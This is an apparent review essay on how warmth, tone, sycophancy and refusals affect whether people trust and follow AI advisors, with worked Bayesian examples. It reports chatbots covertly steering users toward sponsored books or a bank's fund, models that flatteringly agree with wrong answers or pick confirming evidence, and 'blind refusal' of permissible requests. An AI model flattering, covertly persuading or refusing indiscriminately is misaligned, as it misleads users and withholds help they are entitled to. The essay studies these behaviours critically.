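Participants trusted AI players less than humans overall, but the table shows that the whole gap came from ill-disposed AI players. Samson and Zaleskiewicz suggest that an AI with its own goals reminds people of the fear that AI could turn against humanity, though they did not measure that fear. The extra distrust of ill-disposed AI had a p-value of 0.04, so it needs replication. The evidence for the main effect of warmth is much stronger.

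The effect of skill on how many tokens participants sent did not differ detectably between well-disposed and ill-disposed players (p = 0.80), and this was no different for AI. This fits poorly with the argument from hostile ability, which predicts that people fear skill in the service of bad intentions and so should have sent fewer tokens to a skilled ill-disposed player than to an unskilled one. Participants seem instead to have counted skill slightly in a player's favour, whatever the player's intentions. With only about 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, it supports the claim that intentions matter more than skill, but not the usual explanation for it.

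### How far a trust game resembles taking advice

The trust game's design may favour warmth, because a participant's earnings depend on how much the other player chooses to return, and returning tokens takes no skill. It is also unclear what 10/10 skill would mean, since a skilled player might be good at earning tokens for both sides or at keeping them.

Advice on how long a paint job will take is nearly the reverse. The user can usually assume that the assistant has no stake in the answer, so g in the formula above is close to 1 and the chance that the advice is right depends almost entirely on ability. The 0.10 and 0.01 therefore apply to one game, and another task could easily reverse them.

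The descriptions also stated what the other player wanted. If participants had fully believed this, they should have sent all 10 tokens to a player who wanted what was best for them and none to one who cared only about itself. They sent about 6.3 tokens to the first and between 3.5 and 4.9 to the second. Outside the laboratory, users have to work out an assistant's purpose for themselves. The words "partner" and "opponent" may also have changed how participants saw the game, as well as the other player's goals.

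The experiment also did not vary tone, and nobody greeted or praised the participants. Their ratings of the other player's friendliness and trustworthiness were still closely correlated (0.79), so people who knew only a player's goals also formed a view of how friendly it was. This does not show that people infer good intentions from a friendly tone.

### Cooperating with agents that have their own goals

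In an earlier set of experiments, participants could discover an AI agent's goals by playing with it. For *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) had 501 people play Coins, a game in which two players of different colours move around a small room collecting coins. Under the original rules, any coin earns its collector one point, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player two. The researchers trained some agents to raise only their own score and others to raise both players' scores. They made half of each kind clumsy by overriding each chosen move with 50% probability.

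In the first two studies, which had 200 participants in total, people strongly preferred agents they had rated as warmer. At a given level of warmth, though, they preferred agents they had rated as less competent. They also liked the selfish agent better when it was clumsy than when it played well, as we would expect from the argument from hostile ability. In the third study, 301 participants played one round with an agent, then chose whether to play the next with it or alone. Perceived warmth predicted their choice, but perceived competence did not.

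In the original game, even a considerate agent's skill earned the participant nothing, so participants had little to gain from a competent partner. One participant admitted to stealing coins from a clumsy agent because it was easy. But rivalry may not fully explain the preference for less competent agents, since it persisted in the second study, where the agent also earned the participant two points whenever it took a coin of its own colour.

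The 2023 paper by McKee and colleagues includes a similar experiment in which 1,040 people could transfer tokens to an AI player. In the first round, they transferred more if they thought it was warm, while its perceived competence made no detectable difference. In the second round, after seeing how it played, both judgements predicted transfers, though warmth did so more strongly. This is some of the better evidence that perceived intentions affect behaviour earlier than perceived competence does. But the paper also reports that when people described AI systems in their own words, they wrote slightly more about competence than about warmth. For systems used in areas such as hiring and health care, competence took up 11.5% of an average description and warmth 8.5%. McKee and colleagues raise the possibility that the usual priority of warmth does not hold for machines.

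### Choosing whose advice to take

The experiments described so far involve partners in a game, but Gilad, Amir and Levontin (2021), in *The effects of warmth and competence perceptions on users' choice*, studied products that give advice. They found that more people chose a high-warmth system than a high-competence one, even when the warm system was clearly less competent. According to *Winning Warmth in AI Systems*, a summary from the researchers' university, Technion, more than 1,600 people took part, and "warmth" meant whom the system mainly benefited. The systems had no face or personality, so friendliness played no part.

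In one choice, both systems recommended car insurance. The first used data from 1,000 insurance plans, and its developers had built it to help people like the participants. The second used a state-of-the-art neural network and data from a million plans, but its purpose was to help insurance agents make better offers. Most participants chose the first.

Users who put competence first could also make this choice, even though it seems to favor warmth. A system that is excellent at helping agents sell may be poor at finding a customer the cheapest suitable policy, and a thousand plans could be enough for finding one. Knowing whom a system serves therefore also helps users judge what it does well. In an article by the American Technion Society, Gilad attributes the result to users wanting to know whom a system answers to and who takes priority when needs conflict.

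People will even pay for an advisor that serves only them. Schleef (2026) let participants choose between personalised recommendation algorithms, and many were willing to pay for the one that gave better recommendations, though the amounts varied widely. When participants had to use a biased algorithm, they ended up with worse options than when they used one that considered only their interests.

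*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) looked at a subtler sign of being on someone's side, which is reasoning from that person's values. The researchers gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisors replied to each. One recommended the option the participant's values favoured, for reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same option for different reasons. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the other option, arguing for instance that a good friend also avoids overextending themselves.

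When participants chose which advisor they would want to ask, they picked the one that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that shared both their decision and their reasons 31%, and the one that shared only their decision 29%. They may have favored the first because they care more about shared values than about agreement, or because it was the only one to recommend the other option and they wanted a second opinion. The two advisors that recommended the same option differed only in their reasons, and people chose them about equally often, which weakens the first explanation. Park and colleagues did not include a fourth advisor with both the opposite recommendation and different reasons, which would have helped to separate the explanations.

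The researchers then asked which advisor, if any, participants would use for new tasks, such as handling an apology or screening job applicants. Participants refused all three advisors 12% of the time when the advisor would only be consulted, and 38% of the time when it would act for them on the same tasks. People are more exposed to what a machine might do when it acts for them, so the increase is consistent with worries about its aims. Worries about mistakes would produce the same pattern, as would the feeling that people should write their own apologies.

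### Working with a teammate nobody suspects

Competence is a stronger predictor in research on whether people use what an AI knows. *Social perception in Human-AI teams* (Harris-Watson, Larson and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies. In the first, 536 people watched a video of an AI system, such as IBM Watson or a robot from the film *Interstellar*, and imagined it joining a team they had worked in. In the second, 185 people solved problems in small teams with an AI called Vero, which was really a person reading mostly from a script. The table shows how strongly ratings of warmth and competence each predicted three responses, with the other rating held constant.

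| | Imagined teammate: warmth | Imagined teammate: competence | Vero: warmth | Vero: competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Changing how the team works** | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| **Using the AI's knowledge** | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| **Accepting it as a teammate** | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.58 |

Using a teammate's knowledge is the response closest to taking advice, and with Vero, warmth had practically no effect on it once competence was accounted for. However, the questionnaire measured knowledge use with statements such as that the AI was more knowledgeable than the rest of the team. Agreeing with this is almost the same as calling the AI competent, so a strong link between perceived competence and this measure was almost inevitable. The questionnaire did not measure whether anyone acted on what Vero said.

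The study also gave participants little reason to doubt Vero's intentions, since it had joined their team and had nothing to gain at their expense. The study's warmth scale used contrasts such as sad and happy, which describe demeanour better than intentions. In the formula, if everyone assumes goodwill, only differences in ability affect the value of the advice. So these results count against the idea that warmth always comes first, but they don't show what happens when people doubt an advisor's intentions.

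### Following an advisor with a known interest

A fairer test would be to tell people that an advisor has something to gain and see whether they follow its advice less. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) ran such a test in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, where participants chose between two providers of the same index fund. Because their fees differed, one provider was certain to leave the investor better off, though this was hard to see. Some participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to promote one provider, chosen at random.

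Compared with no advice, a neutrally presented chatbot raised the share of people choosing the better provider by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted that provider, and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The chatbot had just as much influence on other participants, who were told that it came from their bank, which had a financial interest in their choice. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that perceived good intentions come first. The bank gained when people chose its favoured provider, whether or not that provider was better, so anyone who took the disclosure seriously had good reason to discount the recommendation.

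Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, found much the same for books. In two experiments, 2,012 people picked an e-book to receive from a catalogue in which the researchers had secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When a chatbot tried to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. When the researchers warned another group beforehand that the chatbot would promote certain books, and labelled those books "Sponsored", the figure fell only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

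Some evidence supports the other side. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites a finding by Farmer and Harding that explicit signs of a profit motive can lower what people will pay for AI-recommended products relative to human-recommended ones. This resembles the extra penalty for ill-disposed AI in the trust game. A sponsored book is also less of a concern than an opponent, because the reader may still enjoy it and loses little by choosing badly.

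People in these conversations may also have been persuaded by the chatbot's arguments rather than deferring to it, since a good reason to choose a book is still good no matter who is paying. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its intent, it persuaded fewer people (40.7%), presumably because it had to hold back its sales pitch. If suspicion of its motives had been the main obstacle, hiding them should have made it more persuasive.

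The warnings may also never have changed what people thought of the chatbot. Even with labels on the screen, participants averaged only 35% accuracy when the researchers asked them which books it had favoured. At the end, the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone reconsider whether to keep their book or take a dollar instead. The share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in every group that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, including the people who had seen the warning and the labels from the start.

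## Does a friendly manner change decisions or only feelings about the assistant?

If perceived competence decides whose advice people follow, greetings and emojis should make an assistant more likeable without changing anyone's decision, unless they also change how able it seems. If perceived good intentions matter most, people who take friendliness as a sign of goodwill should defer more to a friendly assistant, but people who don't may not, even if they care about goodwill. In the trust game, for example, participants sent more tokens to a player who reportedly wanted what was best for them, though that player never greeted anyone.

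Experiments on tone test whether people treat friendliness as evidence of goodwill or ability. Changing only the tone is hard, because friendlier wording may also be longer or easier to read.

### Friendly arguments against a flood budget

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) is the most direct test. It asked 407 people in the UK to imagine Harborview, a city with worsening floods. Experts had assessed a proposed system of automatic flood barriers and recommended a budget to cover its risks, which would leave less money for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI assistant and answered both questions again.

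The assistant argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, using the same prewritten arguments with everyone. It didn't recommend a decision or openly disagree with the experts. For half the participants, it acted warm by praising their questions ("Great question") and adding emojis. The researchers also varied whether it tailored its explanations with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. Because the city was invented, nobody arrived with an opinion about it, and neither the experts nor the assistant had the right answer.

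| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Initial approvers who then rejected the budget |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral, not tailored** | 11.5 points | 60% |
| **Warm, not tailored** | 4.0 points | 58% |
| **Neutral, tailored** | 4.4 points | 54% |
| **Warm, tailored** | 8.2 points | 56% |

Without tailoring, warmth made the assistant about 7.5 points less persuasive. With tailoring, the warm assistant was slightly more persuasive than the neutral one, though that difference could be due to chance. Averaged over both versions, warmth had no detectable effect on confidence in the experts.

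Warmth made no visible difference to the decisions. Among people who had first approved the budget, 57% switched to rejecting it after talking to a warm assistant, and the same share did so after talking to a neutral one. With about 145 initial approvers in each group, the experiment could have missed a true difference of around ten points.

Yazan and colleagues suggest that tone affected confidence but not decisions because a shift of a few points was too small to change a yes-or-no answer. Switch rates don't capture changes that small, so the result doesn't rule out minor effects of tone on what people think. But more than half of the initial approvers abandoned the experts' recommendation in every version, which suggests that most of the assistant's influence came from something other than its manner.

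### Why the warm assistant persuaded less

The neutral assistant may have seemed cold but competent, like the lawyers and career women whose supposed review of a shower foam was so persuasive. Yazan and colleagues also cite earlier research in which emoticons made people seem less competent in formal settings, and suggest that praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade. They didn't test any of these explanations.

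Warm answers were no longer than neutral ones, but they were easier to read, scoring 34 rather than 26 on a standard scale of reading ease. When the researchers accounted for this difference, the estimated effect of warmth shrank by about a third, and what remained could be due to chance. This doesn't establish that readability was the cause, because among people who talked to the same version of the assistant, those who received easier answers were not detectably more or less persuaded. Since warmth and readability changed together, this experiment can't fully separate their effects.

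Tailoring added about 21 words to answers that were otherwise 98 words long, and made them easier to read. Tailoring alone reduced persuasion about as much as warmth alone did. The extra analogies contained no information about the budget, so they may have diluted the arguments. But tailoring added as many words to the warm answers as to the neutral ones, and it reduced persuasion only when the tone was neutral. Length therefore can't explain why the two features were more persuasive together than separately. Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references fit a warm style and clash with a neutral one, though they didn't ask participants whether the answers seemed natural. If they are right, a greeting's effect on persuasion depends on the rest of the message.

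On the trust questionnaire, people who scored higher on "competent trust" were more likely to reject the budget, as the assistant's arguments implied they should. "Emotional trust", or feeling secure, comfortable and content about relying on the assistant, did not predict their decisions. The three statements that measured competent trust were that the assistant was honest, that it had integrity and that its information was unbiased. Despite the name, none of these is about ability. They come closer to what Leach and colleagues call morality, so the result fits the view that perceived good intentions matter.

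The evidence for that view is still weak because participants answered the questionnaire after deciding, so some may have called the assistant honest because they had just followed its advice. A more informative result is that warmth didn't detectably raise either kind of trust. Participants noticed the friendly tone, rating the warm assistants 5.4 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral ones 4.5, but they didn't take it as a sign of honesty.

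### Greetings in a trivia game

*REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) isolates deference more cleanly, because participants never saw the advice. Fifty Americans read trivia questions and only the start of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...". They could rely on the agent or say that they would look up the answer later. Relying on the agent earned points if it was right and lost points if it was wrong, while looking up the answer earned nothing. Participants therefore had little to go on except the question, the agent's wording and their impression of the agent.

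Each participant played with two agents that expressed the same mix of certainty and doubt. One began half its replies with a greeting, such as "I'm happy to help!" On average, the greetings raised ratings of the agent's warmth by 33% and its competence by 8%, but reliance by only 1.7%. "I'm happy to help!" had the largest effect on both warmth (49%) and reliance (2.9%). "I'm here to help" raised warmth by 26% and reliance by a negligible 0.1%.

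Zhou and colleagues looked at which impressions went with greater reliance. They grouped participants by how differently they saw the two agents, and compared the groups' average changes in reliance. The correlation was 0.96 for perceived competence and 0.78 for perceived warmth, but averaging within groups inflates these figures by removing much of the variation between individuals. In a regression, which gives a better sense of scale, perceived competence explained 33% of the variation in reliance, perceived warmth 7% and perceived humanlikeness 6%. These shares must overlap, since all three judgements, together with differences between users, explained only 34%. Perceived warmth therefore seems to add very little to what perceived competence already explains.

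This supports the competence view, with reservations. The researchers assigned the greetings but only measured participants' impressions, and someone who has relied on an agent throughout a game may rate it as competent to justify doing so. Participants also knew that their points wouldn't affect their pay. Still, the small effect of the greetings doesn't depend on the correlations, and we would expect a small effect if friendliness mattered mainly by making the agent seem slightly more competent.

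### Other changes of tone

Friendliness is only one of the tones an AI can use. *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (Okoso, Yang and Baba, 2025) compared several in three experiments with 845 online workers. Participants rated how much they wanted to see invented films, gave their opinions on disputed topics such as school uniforms, or estimated how likely real defendants were to reoffend. They did each task first without help, then with an AI's explanation in a neutral tone, and finally with the same explanation in an assigned tone. The assigned tones included formal, authoritative and humorous, plus romantic for the films and casual for the other two tasks. A control group saw the neutral tone again.

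Tone had no detectable overall effect on the film ratings or the estimates of reoffending. It did affect opinions on disputed topics, but only the humorous tone differed from the others. The casual tone, which Okoso and colleagues defined as relaxed, friendly and conversational, did not differ reliably from the neutral one. Jokes can change how people read an argument in ways that ordinary friendliness doesn't, so the result for humor is weak evidence about the effects of greetings and warmth.

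Opposite reactions can also cancel out in an average. In the reoffending task, one participant found the casual explanation "more human and trustworthy", while another thought the tone inappropriate for such a serious subject. Older participants who saw romantic film advertisements tended to lower their ratings, while those who saw formal ones tended to raise them. But cancellation can't explain the null result for reoffending, because the researchers measured how far estimates moved, regardless of direction. A more likely reason the effect would be underestimated is that participants judged the same defendants three times and may have wanted to stay consistent with their earlier answers.

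People may respond more to a tone that resembles their own than to friendliness itself. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) tested this in *Annie, Are You Okay?* with 240 American investors, who ranked three pharmaceutical stocks before and after discussing them with an AI. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. It matched its style to the personality of half the participants, using exclamation marks and emojis with highly extraverted people, for example, and used a flat tone with the rest.

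Of the people who got a matching style, 53% changed their ranking, compared with 41% of the others. That difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The matching style also brought people no closer to the AI's ranking. Each person's stocks moved a total of 1.22 places toward their positions in the AI's ranking, on average, with a matching style and 1.25 without, out of a maximum of 4.

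Tailoring the arguments to people's lives made a larger difference. When the AI connected the same facts about the stocks to a participant's values, income, age or work, 59% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35% otherwise. The average movement toward the AI's ranking rose from 0.98 to 1.48. But participants did not rate the AI higher for likeability, intelligence, trustworthiness or the quality of its answers, so a developer who tracked only those ratings would have missed its increased influence.

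This result seems to conflict with the flood experiment, where tailoring alone made the assistant less persuasive, but the tailoring was different. An investor's age and income affect how much risk they should take, so they can be a real reason to prefer one stock. A gardener's hobby is irrelevant to a flood budget, even if it provides a good analogy. Tailoring probably works better when it makes an argument more relevant, although the experiments differed in too many other ways to confirm this.

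### Accepting a friendly wrong answer

Some evidence suggests that warmth changes what people accept. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), the team behind the flood experiment gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country is second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. A chatbot suggested an answer to each, and was right about half of them. Participants could question it further or search the web. The warm version gave the same answers as the neutral one, but opened with "Amazing question!", used emotional words and emojis, and ended by offering to explore the topic further.

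When the chatbot was wrong, the odds of a participant choosing its answer were about twice as high with the warm version (p = 0.03). This is the clearest sign in these experiments that a friendly manner can make people defer when they shouldn't. The estimate for correct answers was almost as large but just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057), as did the estimate for all answers together (p = 0.077). Participants therefore seem to have agreed more with the warm chatbot in general, not just when it was wrong.

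Warmth had no detectable effect on accuracy, even for the questions the chatbot got wrong. This is possible because each question had four options, so a participant who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. Warmth also had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answers. Checking was mostly a personal habit, with 82 people visiting other websites for all six questions and 63 for none.

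The finding on wrong answers needs replication. It is one of several comparisons and would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for them. The analysis also adjusted for participants' trust in chatbots and for how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. Participants gave both ratings after seeing the chatbot's answers, so its tone may have affected the ratings, in which case adjusting for them can distort the estimate. Even so, the result is harder to dismiss than a change in ratings because participants made real choices about checkable facts.

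### Higher trust without different behaviour

Warmth and competence both raise ratings of trust, but competence raises them more. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 58 people, mostly of student age, talked to a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence. Each participant met all nine combinations. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while the same change in warmth raised it by 0.6. For usefulness, the differences were 3.0 and 0.5. Warmth also affected how human the chatbot seemed, but competence had no detectable effect on this.

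The comparison is somewhat biased against warmth. Warmth and competence have no common unit, and a chatbot told to be incompetent gives worse answers, so people had good reason to trust it less, whereas an unfriendly one can still give good answers. Nearly all of warmth's effect on trust came between the minimal and medium levels, with no detectable gain from medium to maximal. Kadambi and colleagues measured only ratings, so we can't tell from their results whether anyone would have followed the friendlier chatbot's advice.

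In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. They knew which kind of advisor they had been promised, and that the researchers would carry out the winner's decision with real money.

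Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisors (d = 0.92, nearly one standard deviation) and its advice as more convincing (d = 0.91). But the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and chance could explain these differences.

This experiment compared AI advisors with human advisors, not one tone with another, and the two groups differed in much more than manner. The AI wrote about eight times as many words as the humans and shared more facts and reasons. But their recommendations were almost the same. When they suggested an amount, the AI averaged £36.70 and the humans £35.90. The AI also affirmed what the participant had said or planned in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans, and people have little reason to change a plan their advisor endorses.

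Average donations could also hide deference. If an advisor suggests £36, someone who planned to give £10 may give more and someone who planned to give £60 may give less, and the two changes can cancel out. To find out whether people gave the AI's advice more weight, researchers would have to compare each person's planned donation, the suggested amount and the final donation. The study by Maier and colleagues is therefore good evidence that higher trust doesn't always change an outcome, but weaker evidence that people gave the two sources equal weight.

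### Where tone might matter more

Tone may matter more when people are unsure of the answer. People who know little should give any advisor more weight, so irrelevant cues could affect them more. Yazan and colleagues suggest that uncertainty explains why people in the fact-checking experiment accepted the warm chatbot's mistakes, but they did not vary how uncertain people were. The flood experiment is some evidence against this explanation, since its participants knew nothing about Harborview and tone still made no detectable difference to their decisions. But they had nothing to lose by deciding badly, so they may not have felt very uncertain. A better test would compare the effect of warmth on easy and hard questions with the same stakes.

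Warmth may also matter when the problem is emotional. Someone who asks for help after a break-up may want comfort as well as a correct answer, and in the shower-foam research, warm sources did better when people had been thinking about connection. Kadambi and colleagues tested relationship advice, biology, American history and healthy living. They report that personal topics strengthened the effects on how human and how close the chatbot seemed, but in their main analysis no two topics differed reliably after correction.

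In a second group of 57 people, the chatbot varied in two kinds of empathy. Trust was about half a point higher when the chatbot seemed to understand what the user was feeling than when it showed minimal understanding. When it seemed to share the feeling, it came across as more humanlike, but trust did not detectably rise. Understanding someone's situation is partly an ability, and an advisor who has it can give more suitable advice. So even where warmth seems most relevant, some of its apparent effect may come from perceived competence.

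Tone might also matter more at the unfriendly end of the scale. Participants rated even the neutral assistants above the midpoint for warmth, at 4.5 out of 7 in the flood experiment and 4.8 in the fact-checking one, so both experiments compared a fairly friendly assistant with a friendlier one. Since trust rose between minimal and medium warmth and then levelled off, rudeness might reduce deference even if extra praise doesn't increase it.

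The flood experiment typically took 12 minutes, and the others also measured reactions within a single study session, so none of them tested long use. Over several months, a friendly manner might come to matter less, because users can see how an assistant behaves and have less need to guess its intentions from its tone. But people may also consult a pleasant assistant more often. If they give a friendly assistant and a curt one the same weight of 0.3, but ask the friendly one about ten decisions a month and the curt one about two, the friendly assistant influences five times as many decisions, even though its manner hasn't increased deference on any of them.

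## Why an advisor that never disagrees or refuses should carry less weight

An assistant can greet and praise users and still tell them they are wrong. If it never does, users learn little from its agreement. In theory, they should therefore give its advice less weight, and experiments on trust in sycophantic assistants test whether they do. The argument for giving less weight is stronger when an assistant never disagrees than when it never refuses.

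### When agreement is evidence

Suppose a user choosing between two exterior paints is 60% sure they picked the more durable one. They tell an assistant which one they picked, and the assistant agrees. How much more confident should the user now be?

The answer depends on how often the assistant agrees with right choices and how often it agrees with wrong ones. Let p be the user's initial chance of being right, r the share of right choices that the assistant agrees with, and e the share of wrong choices that it agrees with. Agreement can come about in two ways. Either the user is right and the assistant agrees, with probability pr, or the user is wrong and the assistant agrees anyway, with probability (1 − p)e. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

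chance of being right after agreement = pr / (pr + (1 − p)e)

If r and e are equal, the right-hand side reduces to p, so agreement tells the user nothing.

A user who makes the right choice 60% of the time might consult a candid assistant that agrees with 90% of right choices and 30% of wrong ones. When it agrees, the chance that the user is right rises from 60% to 82% (0.54/0.66). If the assistant were a flatterer that agreed with 95% of right choices and 90% of wrong ones, its agreement would raise the chance only to 61% (0.57/0.93).

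| | Candid assistant | Flatterer |
|---|---|---|
| **How often it agrees with this user** | 66% | 93% |
| **User's chance of being right if it agrees** | 82% | 61% |
| **User's chance of being right if it disagrees** | 18% | 43% |

Someone who mistakes the flatterer for the candid assistant will feel 82% sure after hearing it agree, but will be right only 61% of the time. If they would normally ask a professional painter when less than 75% sure, the flatterer's agreement will wrongly persuade them not to. Park and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people can look less closely at an AI's reasoning when they agree with its conclusion, so the user may also miss a bad argument. Asking several assistants may not help either. A user who hears the same answer from three flatterers, and believes they are all candid and independent, will feel 98% sure when only 64% is justified.

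Real assistants may fall between these two examples. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a 2025 study of seven families of language models by Wang and colleagues. When users stated a wrong answer as their opinion, the models agreed 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. If an assistant agreed with 95% of right choices and 64% of wrong ones, its agreement would raise our user's confidence from 60% to 69%.

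An observant user could work out whether their assistant is candid or a flatterer. Suppose the user is right 60% of the time and initially considers the two equally likely. After five agreements in a row, the chance that the assistant is a flatterer is 85%. For a user who is right 95% of the time, the same five agreements raise that chance only to 61%, because a candid assistant would usually agree with them too. People who merely believe that they are nearly always right will reason in the same way, so they may be the slowest to suspect flattery even though they most need to notice it.

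A flatterer's disagreement can still be informative. If an assistant agrees with 99% of right choices and 90% of wrong ones, its agreement is weak evidence that the user is right, but its disagreement should lower the user's confidence from 60% to 13%, a larger drop than the candid assistant's disagreement would justify. An assistant that never disagrees can't provide even this occasional warning, and it is right exactly as often as its user, however much it knows.

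### Evidence chosen to fit

An assistant can also agree by offering evidence that fits what the user already thinks. If the user suspects that oil-based paint lasts longer, the assistant might list only houses where it did. Batista and Griffiths model a user who reasons perfectly but wrongly assumes that such examples are a fair sample.

They prove that, on average, this user's beliefs don't move toward the truth. The assistant draws its examples from the user's own hypothesis, so across many such users the examples turn up exactly as often as their beliefs predict, and can't shift those beliefs in any direction on average. But each user keeps seeing examples that fit one particular hypothesis and so becomes more and more sure of it, even without vanity or wishful thinking.

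Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to guess the hidden rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. They told a chatbot their guess, saw another sequence that fitted the rule, and guessed again. When the sequences were random, 29.5% of participants found the rule. When an unmodified GPT-5.1 chose the sequences, only 5.9% did. The unmodified model also raised participants' confidence about as much as a version that the researchers had told to confirm participants' guesses.

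The support for the theory is incomplete. Participants found the rule more often when the chatbot tried to disconfirm their guesses than when it tried to confirm them (14.1% versus 8.4%), but the difference could be due to chance. Praise also seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples. When the researchers told the chatbot to validate participants enthusiastically, without telling it which sequences to show, 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with the unmodified model.

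### Does pleasantness suggest a lack of ability?

Few users will do these calculations, but an agreeable assistant might still lose authority if people take pleasantness as a sign of limited ability. Psychologists call this the compensation effect. Judd, James-Hawkins and colleagues (2005), in *Fundamental dimensions of social judgment*, had people read about two groups, one described as warmer than the other. Participants tended to rate the less warm group as more competent, though nothing they had read about its ability justified this. When the descriptions differed in competence instead, participants tended to rate the less competent group as warmer. Cuddy, Glick and Beninger (2011) review similar patterns in workplaces, such as professional women being seen as warmer but less competent once they have children.

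Criticism can make a person seem more competent. In *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983), Teresa Amabile reported that people judged writers of negative book reviews to be more intelligent and expert, but less likeable, than writers of positive ones. An assistant that always gives way may also seem less independent, and Fiske and colleagues included independence in their competence scale.

Compensation, however, appears mainly when people compare two targets. When they judge one person alone, a good impression on one dimension usually improves the other. Most people who consult a chatbot aren't comparing it with a colder one. Even when participants in the trivia game played with two agents, greetings slightly raised the friendlier agent's perceived competence. Compensation also concerns how warm someone seems, so it gives no reason to expect that a curt assistant will lose authority by always agreeing.

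### When people discount flattery

People can also discount praise because they suspect the motive behind it. Edward Jones, whose book *Ingratiation* (1964) founded research on the subject, observed that people have more to gain from flattery when they depend more on someone's approval, but their motive is also more obvious. Roos Vonk found in *The Slime Effect* (1998) that people quickly came to dislike someone who was pleasant to superiors and unpleasant to subordinates.

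Observers can notice that pattern because they see how the flatterer treats different people. A chatbot's user normally sees only their own conversations, so they can't tell that it praises everyone else's questions too. Vonk (2002) found that people who received flattery liked the flatterer more than onlookers did, which suggests that the people being flattered are often less suspicious than onlookers, even though they have more reason to be suspicious.

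Praise may still affect people who know it is empty. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon Sycophants*, had people work with a computer that praised them. Participants who knew that the praise had nothing to do with the quality of their work responded about as positively as those who thought it was sincere. The experiment measured how people felt about the computer and their own performance, but not whether they gave its advice more weight.

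### Refusing, disagreeing and admitting ignorance

Instead of going along with a user, an assistant can disagree with a claim, admit that it doesn't know something, or decline a request it could fulfil. *Cannot or Should Not?*, a paper on how models learn to refuse, classes the last two as "cannot" and "should not" refusals, which give users different information.

When an assistant admits ignorance, its other answers can become more credible. Suppose it is right 90% of the time on three-quarters of questions and 50% of the time on the rest. If it answers everything, it is right 80% of the time. If it says "I don't know" to the harder questions, the answers it does give are right 90% of the time. Under the rule derived earlier for choices between two answers, a user who is 85% sure of their own answer should keep it when the assistant that answers everything disagrees, but switch when the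 assistant that admits ignorance does.

A refusal on ethical grounds may show that an assistant has standards besides pleasing the user, though it isn't direct evidence of accuracy. Some people will take such a refusal as a sign of integrity, while others may conclude that the assistant serves its maker. Like agreement, refusal is informative only if it is selective. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies the ways models refuse, cites evidence of "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people evade rules even when the rules are unjust or absurd. An assistant that refuses this indiscriminately gives users little reason to respect its judgement.

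### How people rate refusals

People generally dislike being refused. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' replies to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Normal replies won 36% of their comparisons, refusals for technical reasons won 16% and refusals for ethical reasons won 8%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of their comparisons against normal replies. The penalty was smaller when the prompt was clearly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed the prompt. These votes measure preference, and it is unsurprising that people preferred replies that did what they had asked.

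*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of denying a user's request in two studies. Participants found brief, unexplained denials the most frustrating and least useful, and generally appreciated replies that diverted them to something else.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate eight replies each. The questions looked harmless, such as how vaccines work, but the researchers asked participants to imagine either a benign or a malicious reason for asking. The ratings depended heavily on the type of reply and little on the imagined reason. The table gives the average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 7, implied by their regression.

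| Reply | Satisfaction | Ethically appropriate | Transparent | Frustration | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full answer** | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| **Partial compliance** | 4.1 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| **Refusal with a reason** | 2.8 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| **Refusal with an alternative** | 2.8 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
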